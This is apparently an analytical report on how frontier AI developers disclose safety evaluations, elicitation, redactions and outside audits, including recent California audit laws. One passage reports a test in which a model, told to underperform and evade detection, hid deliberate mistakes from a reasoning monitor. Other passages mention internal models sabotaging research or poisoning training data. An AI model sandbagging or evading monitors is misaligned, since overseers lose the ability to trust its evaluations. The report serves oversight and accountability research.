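The main releases of autumn 2026 look better. Anthropic and OpenAI each published cards for new models in September and again in November. In October Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has more than 90 pages, including sections on independent external testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The lawmakers had complained that the Gemini 2.5 card had no substantive detail about outside tests.

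It is harder to tell whether Google's cards now arrive on time. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives October 13 as the date for Argon, but most dates on the list are those of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, which doesn't show that the model launched without a card or that there was a six-page version. An archived copy of a list can also mislead. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model on November 18, so its absence from a copy whose newest entry is November 5 is not evidence of a missing card. Anyone checking a developer's timing should save the page on launch day.

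### What comes out by other routes

Some omissions become visible only when the missing information appears elsewhere. The British lawmakers complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined Gemini 2.5. When Nolan asked about the letter, a Google spokesperson said the institute had. The fact was apparently harmless to Google, but the company confirmed it only after a public letter and a journalist's question.

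Developers also leave out information about their training data. Journalists have reported many deals in which AI companies pay publishers for text, yet Wan and colleagues found that only IBM named the licensed sources behind its model. Lawsuits can reveal more than journalists can, because courts can make a company produce its records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, the judge found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Readers can't tell from the phrase "proprietary mix" in Anthropic's September card whether a dataset contains pirated material.

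This method can find facts that no checklist would cover, but it usually finds them late. It can also be unfair to the developer, which may not have known those facts when it published. Before calling something an omission, a critic should find out when the developer learned of it.

### Models at work inside the company

By the time a developer publishes a system card, its staff may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. During that time, outsiders might not know that the model exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could insert flaws into the company's code, distort its safety research or poison the next model's training data.

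The law covers part of this gap. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a summary every quarter, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. But these summaries are confidential, and Charnock and colleagues object that the rules do not specify what developers should report about internal use. Companies also volunteer some details. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely. But developers tend to publish such details when they release a model, so a use unrelated to a release can go unreported.

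Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. They would start with four that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

1. Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
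4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the hardest to answer vaguely. "Our experts review changes to the training process" would be true whether they reviewed 95 percent of the changes or 5 percent. A percentage in each report would let outsiders see whether human review was shrinking.

Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, redacted where necessary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. This is meant to address two of the main objections, that details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it and that rivals could learn a company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that companies may avoid looking for problems if they have to publish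 what they find. Confidential reports would only partly solve this, since a company may worry more about its regulator seeing the findings than about the public seeing them.

Charnock and colleagues also think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report could later count against them. That seems too optimistic, since a false report is a risk to the company only if someone can discover that it is false, and they admit that this is hard without access to the internal models.

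### Telling a reasoned redaction from a silent omission

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details, but not all. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which a company can usually describe safely, from specific safeguards such as a monitoring system, where a description may reveal the weak points. A general appeal to security therefore does not justify silence about both.

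Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Google told the index team that figures for its computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. In its reports, Anthropic uses the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information is proprietary. Google's explanation is better because it identifies a particular fact and a particular harm, so a critic can ask whether a rounded figure would do the same damage. Anthropic's is too general to challenge in this way.

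Legal reasons for withholding information are harder to judge. The German developer Aleph Alpha told Bommasani and colleagues that it could not share its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. A lawyer can check that claim. But Wan and colleagues suspect that many companies withhold information about their data because of copyright lawsuits, and about risks because the information could make them liable. A company is unlikely to give either reason in a system card, so it may have a reason even if it states none.

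Suppose a developer runs nine biology tests and its model does alarmingly well on two of them. The developer could publish the other seven results and never mention these two, which would be a silent omission. It could add that it has "withheld some results for safety reasons", which is better, but readers still would not know how many results were missing or whether they were bad. Or it could write that it ran nine tests, that the model exceeded the danger threshold on two, that it is withholding the questions because they describe how to make a pathogen, and that a named government institute has the full results. The last version lets readers take the two bad results into account without revealing anything about the pathogen.

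Other companies' disclosures provide a further check. If several competitors publish a type of information without apparent harm, a developer that withholds it should explain why its case is different. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

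SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

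## Testing whether the reported results support the safety claim

A developer can publish every result it has and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support. Readers can check for this without access to the model by finding where the developer draws a conclusion about safety from a score in the system card and asking what justifies that conclusion. Only outside checks can establish whether the scores themselves are accurate.

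### From a score to a release decision

The developer's safety framework describes a dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nobody can responsibly test that by having novices make weapons, so the developer gives the model questions that stand in for the real task and picks a score as the threshold. The argument then goes like this:

1. A model that could give this help would score at least T on the test.
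2. This model scored below T.
3. Therefore this model can't give this help, and the developer can release it without the safeguards a dangerous model would need.

The logic is valid, so any weakness has to be in the first two steps. The first is a claim about the world that the developer has to defend. The second is useful only if the test drew out the model's best performance.

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so a low score can rule out the ability to do the work, but a high score can't prove the model has it. Once a model scores above the threshold, the developer can no longer use that test to argue the model is harmless. The developer then has to find a harder test, or assume the model is dangerous and show that the safeguards are good enough.

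Developers name their thresholds differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels", while OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work without people.

### OpenAI's biology tests for o3

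OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and judged it to be below the High threshold in biology. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". In June, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared such conclusions with the published results in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), and argued that OpenAI never explained how it had concluded that o3 was below High.

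The card reported four biology tests, which covered long written answers on biological risk, virology experiments that had gone wrong, errors in laboratory protocols, and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. o3 did so well on one test that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that its scores would soon no longer distinguish strong models. o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three.

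OpenAI did not give a threshold for these tests. If the threshold was expert-level performance, o3 had reached it on three tests. If it was higher, OpenAI needed to explain why a model that troubleshoots experiments better than specialists would not meaningfully help a novice. Stein-Perlman claimed that the results did not rule out that o3 was dangerous, but did not claim to have shown that it was.

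OpenAI could have given a decent answer, which one reader offered in reply to Stein-Perlman. The reader defended very high thresholds because these tests do not require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model may outperform experts on them and still be of little use in practice. OpenAI may well have thought the same, but a company that believes this should publish its reasoning so that biologists can challenge it.

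The virology result also shows that a test's format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 scored 44 percent on that version and o1 scored 35 percent.

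Human virologists average 22 percent on the harder version. OpenAI now uses 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its threshold for High on this test. o3 had already exceeded that score in April 2025. A single test would not have settled the rating, and OpenAI may have been right that o3 was just short of High. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High, so it evidently thought the margin was small.

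Stein-Perlman found a different gap in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic thought that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but placed Sonnet 4 "below the thresholds of concern". It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had led to this conclusion. It also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is not reassuring because a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

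### Whether the test drew out the model's abilities

In evaluations, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. When elicitation is poor, a score below the threshold is weak evidence for the safety claim.

Meta ran cybersecurity tests on its models and concluded from the low scores that they were not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The models turned out not to be dangerous anyway, but Meta's results did not support that conclusion.

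The number of attempts matters too. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. Someone writing an exploit can run each version to see whether it works, which makes many attempts realistic, while someone growing a virus may lose weeks to each failure.

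Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because developers publish too little about elicitation for a systematic study. The examples show that the problem can be large, but not how common it is. Some gaps may have innocent causes. For example, METR got a Claude model to score 0.51 on a set of research tasks where Anthropic got only 0.21, but Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable.

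The developer may also have tested the wrong version of the model. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a biology test even if it could answer the questions, and anyone who gets around the refusals can get those answers. A developer should therefore test a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and test the product it will release to measure the safeguards. Most of the scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page are for the model with its safeguards on. Customers need those scores, but a low one wouldn't show whether the model has hidden abilities.

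Safeguards can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A refusal rate in a system card therefore means little unless the developer states which variant it comes from.

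Even with a good test, the choice of statistical method can determine the conclusion. OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and split the task into five stages. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) reports that experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five, and that their combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses. The usual correction for this divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, so a 5 percent level becomes 1 percent for each stage, and by that standard OpenAI found no significant effect. The correction makes sense when a positive result on any one of five unrelated tests would count as a discovery. An attacker has to complete all five stages, so Chan is right that the combined improvement was the better measure.

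### Three model reports against the STREAM checklist

To find out how much of this information developers report, Reed and his coauthors used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They had helped write it with experts from government, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as one set for tests that people grade and another for tests that a model grades. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, the human comparison, and how the developer interprets the results.

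Three reviewers applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two reviewers scored each criterion independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
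| OpenAI, o3 | Long answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight were fully met. Much of the missing information was therefore the kind of information a competitor had already published. On the virology test, Google gave the margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margin of error.

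Comparing a model's scores with those of human experts can change how the results look. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon, and compared its scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. On the virology test, the comparison favors Gemini because the humans took the harder version.

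None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For example, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on "bioweapons knowledge". Without a sample, nobody outside the company could tell whether the questions tested textbook facts or the ability to plan an attack.

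STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a dangerous model could still get a perfect score. The review covers only three reports, one risk area and one type of test, and it excludes experiments that measure how much a model helps people. The review describes an impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Two developers' cards in late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes several details missing from the o3 card. For each of the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is High in biology, the card gives the number of questions and a percentage threshold based on how human experts performed.

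| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The last column is an upper limit on what Astra knows, since it assumes the model could have answered every question it refused. On the tacit-knowledge test, this assumption moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it. OpenAI treated the model as High because it passed three of the four thresholds. A reader can follow that reasoning and dispute it, for instance by noting that OpenAI suspects two of the tests are saturated.

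But this conclusion is easier to support because it accepts that the model may be dangerous. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's other conclusion, that Astra is below Critical. It comes from four other tests, in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them, in one case scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI based these thresholds mainly on internal discussion and outside experts' opinions, and it reports no human scores on the tests. For three of them, it writes that setting a threshold "is difficult". It also doesn't state whether it chose the thresholds before seeing Astra's scores. The tests are also rather indirect measures of the danger, since one involves viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

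A test that OpenAI has now retired shows why a low score alone is poor evidence. Astra had to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target, and it scored zero against a threshold of 30 percent. Its weaker predecessor scored 7.6 percent, so the zero probably reflects the test more than Astra's ability. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that there was only one right answer. To its credit, OpenAI published this flaw along with the score.

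The Astra card also raises a problem that no STREAM criterion covers. A low score supports a safety claim only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, which isn't evidence that it underperforms unasked, but low scores from a model that can hide deliberate mistakes this well deserve less trust than low scores used to.

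Thresholds are still missing elsewhere. Astra scored 78 percent on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments. In its September text, OpenAI described this score as below its threshold for High in AI self-improvement but did not state the threshold, so readers could not tell how close the score was. Ten weeks later, OpenAI rated the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in that field, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 does separate the tests it used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments", which answers Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers could not tell which tests mattered. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test that OpenAI labels "exploratory", in which the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments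 will support.

Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 does better on the human comparison and the version tested, because experts in its weapons exercises rated the model against human specialists and generally used a snapshot without safeguards. The step from these ratings to the card's conclusion is weak, because the three chemists disagreed so widely that the result could depend on which experts took part. Mowshowitz complains that the November card doesn't state its decision points, the same complaint that Reed and colleagues made about all three reports in 2025.

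Anthropic still argues by comparison, but sometimes more soundly. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which was already in general use. If Fable 5 was acceptable and the safeguards are as strong, a model that is no more capable should be acceptable too. The Sonnet 4 comparison did not meet the first condition, because Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was safe without strong safeguards. The Opus 5 argument still has a gap, because a model that is no more capable overall can still be more capable in virology.

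More developers now report tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In spring 2025, the company had said only that it planned such tests.

As models pass more thresholds, the case for release depends increasingly on safeguards. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the previous model. Here too, OpenAI reports the result without stating the minimum the safeguards had to reach. OpenAI argues that one bad answer matters less because an attacker would need tailored help at many steps. That is a reason to tolerate some failures, but readers can't determine from it how many are acceptable.

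Stein-Perlman doubted that test results would much affect what companies did. The Astra card is some evidence against this. OpenAI reports that it tightened security even for internal use after finding that the model might reach Critical in cybersecurity, and that it paused work that did not comply.

### What judgment and secrecy can excuse

Developers give two main reasons for leaving gaps in these arguments. The first is that thresholds require judgment, because the science is young and no single score marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Reed and colleagues accept this and do not ask for binding cutoffs. They suggest that developers publish in advance the results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, and revise them later if necessary. The need for judgment therefore excuses a developer from having a mechanical rule, but not from explaining how it weighed the results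 or describing a result that would have worried it.

The other reason to withhold details is that they can help attackers. OpenAI does not name the products in which Astra found security flaws that may still be unpatched. It also withholds the scenarios it uses to plan for biological attacks, though it showed them to selected outsiders. Its published section on safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, parts of which OpenAI considers useful to attackers. These omissions are reasonable, and STREAM gives credit for information withheld for security reasons if a third party vouches for it.

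Security can also justify withholding most test questions and some elicitation methods. Another reason not to publish a whole test is that later models may learn the answers in training. Publishing a single sample question with the pathogen's name removed avoids most of both problems, and OpenAI published redacted examples of this kind in 2024. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of questions, the margin of error, the experts' scores, the version tested or the threshold, so a developer that omits these needs another reason.

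## Having outsiders check the claims

A system card can be complete and well argued and still be wrong, because the developer produced most of the numbers. Anyone with an account can check some of its claims. For example, if the developer reports that its released model scores 70 percent on a public benchmark, a researcher can give the model the same questions and count the right answers.

Outsiders can't check other claims without the company's help. A developer may write that it kept a benchmark's questions out of the training data, but the finished model could score high whether or not that is true. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so the public had no way to check what Anthropic wrote in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own research. Safeguards are harder to test than they look. A customer who asks for help with a pathogen sees a refusal, but can't tell whether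 the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. SecureBio could tell for GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied variants with the outer filters off.

### From rerunning a test to an audit required by law

The easiest check is for outsiders to rerun the developer's tests on the public model. This can expose a wrong score or a weak test, as it did with Meta's cybersecurity tests. The developer can't stop outsiders from publishing their results, although it can close the account of someone who keeps asking a closed model about pathogens. Once anyone can download the model, closing accounts no longer prevents such testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and those of Claude and GPT models "Partnership". The main drawback is that outsiders get the model at the same time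 as everyone else, including people who would misuse it.

Evaluators who work with the developer before release can find a problem while it can still be fixed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside testers of o3 received early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. It also arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and let the testers use their own methods.

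The contract determines who can publish the results. OpenAI told the institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what is published unless the testers may also publish on their own. Testers may also have little to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

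A reviewer can also read the developer's risk report, often in a fuller version than the public gets, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For the review of its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear and commented on what Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

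Its next review was harsher. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. But a reviewer at this level works mostly from what the company provides. METR noted that this part of the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

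The developer may be able to suppress such a review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR researchers did not change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it is hard to judge how companies use such vetoes, because readers might never hear of a vetoed review.

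Embedded assessors go further. They are outside evaluators with staff-like access to a developer, under an agreement on scope and publication. They can look things up, question the staff who did the work, and compare what the company writes in private with what it publishes. METR had already tried something close to this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and decided which non-public information it could disclose.

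All these arrangements, except tests of the public model, depend on the developer's consent. A statutory audit is compulsory. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An auditor with legal powers can find out whether a company followed its own safety framework, which no test of the model would reveal. The statute determines how much of the audit the public sees.

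### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. A month earlier, it had promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands.

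According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

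OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's access at Anthropic seems broader than that of OpenAI's assessors, since an agreed scope limits in advance where an assessor may look. OpenAI relies less on the judgment of a single group. Its right to ask assessors to delay publication could matter a good deal, because if an assessor finds a fault before release but publishes a month afterwards, the public learns of it too late to affect the release. Assessors can presumably refuse, so the effect depends on how often OpenAI asks and how often they agree.

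Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Embedded assessment is hard to repeat because nobody without the same access can redo the work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

OpenAI's agreements are only weeks old, so the best evidence on embedded assessment comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

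METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, but regards that as a guess.

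METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) bears more directly on disclosure. It covers the August report, which METR had also read in a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

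METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR did not find that Anthropic had made a false statement, and the public sentence was true if the central estimate was right. However, the sentence left out the company's own doubt, which matters when judging whether a model has reached a warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered that doubt from the public report or by testing the public model.

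Readers can't follow all of METR's reasoning, though, because METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

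This is a reasonable justification for secrecy, and the table makes the redactions much better than silent omissions. But an outside expert who doubts METR's estimate can't reinterpret the redacted evidence, so the public must rely partly on the assessor instead of the developer.

### What evaluation reports leave out about the evaluators

Readers who have to trust an assessor need to know who it is, who chose it, who paid it and what it could see. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report include this information in a structured form, much as a model card does for a model. To see how much of it evaluators already reported, they scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, some written by developers and others by outside evaluators.

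| Information about the evaluation | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How the developer chose them, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Resources, such as model access, computing power and time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports in the third row, all from developers, mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators. The sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes earned no points for this kind of information, although independence is the main reason to use an outside evaluator.

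When an evaluator reports finding no dangerous ability in a model, readers need to know what access it had to judge how far to trust the finding. The finding is fairly strong evidence if the evaluator had a month with a version without safeguards, but weak evidence if it had three days with the public product.

Staufer and colleagues measured how thoroughly the reports described the process, not how good the evaluations were. An evaluator who admitted to having no outside review, and justified it, would get full marks for that item. Their scale had only three points, so it missed finer differences. The sample is old, and METR's practice has clearly improved. Its autumn 2026 reviews open with a statement of what Anthropic could redact, and Jurkovic and colleagues also state that they worked only from the internal risk report and that their review is "relatively lightweight".

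Developers and evaluators had little outside pressure to do better. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks. Only eight called for reports to cover matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two called for reports to describe the evaluators' access and resources. Experts they interviewed said people judge evaluators mostly informally, by their past work and reputation.

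### California's two audit laws

California has started to set formal standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, but AI developers do not have to undergo audits, despite the impression given by the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The text of the first law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require any developer to hire an auditor or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

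SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties fall on the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors it designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also work out when to suspend or end a designation, for example for a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

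Under SB 813, each designated organization will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding or governance. The reports do not have to include what the organization found at any particular company.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is relevant to the case, though not conclusive, so a developer could use a good audit in its defense.

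The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This presumably includes an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework, since SB 53 requires developers to do so.

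The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, but the summary mentions no duty to publish it. Unless another law requires publication, the company will probably decide whether anyone else sees the results.

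The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade association, opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step toward future audit requirements. That seems right, since for now California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to be audited.

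### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Critics worry that an auditor that needs a company's money or cooperation will go easy on it, while its name still makes the company's claims seem more credible. On this view, a dependent auditor can be worse than none, because readers check the claims less carefully themselves.

Under SB 813, a designated organization may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but a company can still hire the auditor it expects to be most lenient or choose another the following year, and auditors know it can.

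Employment ties create a similar problem, and the legislature weakened the bill's limits on them. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary in CalMatters includes neither limit. Under the version it describes, auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, and may not conduct an audit if they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That general rule might cover an auditor who hopes for a job offer the week after the audit, but someone would have to prove that it applied.

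METR avoids the problem of payment by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, though it does accept access to the companies' models and free tokens for using them. Anthropic also states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A large consulting firm such as Accenture would find it harder than a small nonprofit to meet this standard in spirit, and a reader of an Accenture assessment has reason to want to know what other business Accenture does with the developer.

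METR's dependence on companies for access is more serious. A company may not invite back an evaluator who annoys it, and the evaluator could then test only the public model. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that companies give access to proprietary models voluntarily, so a right to publish without a veto protects the current report more than future access.

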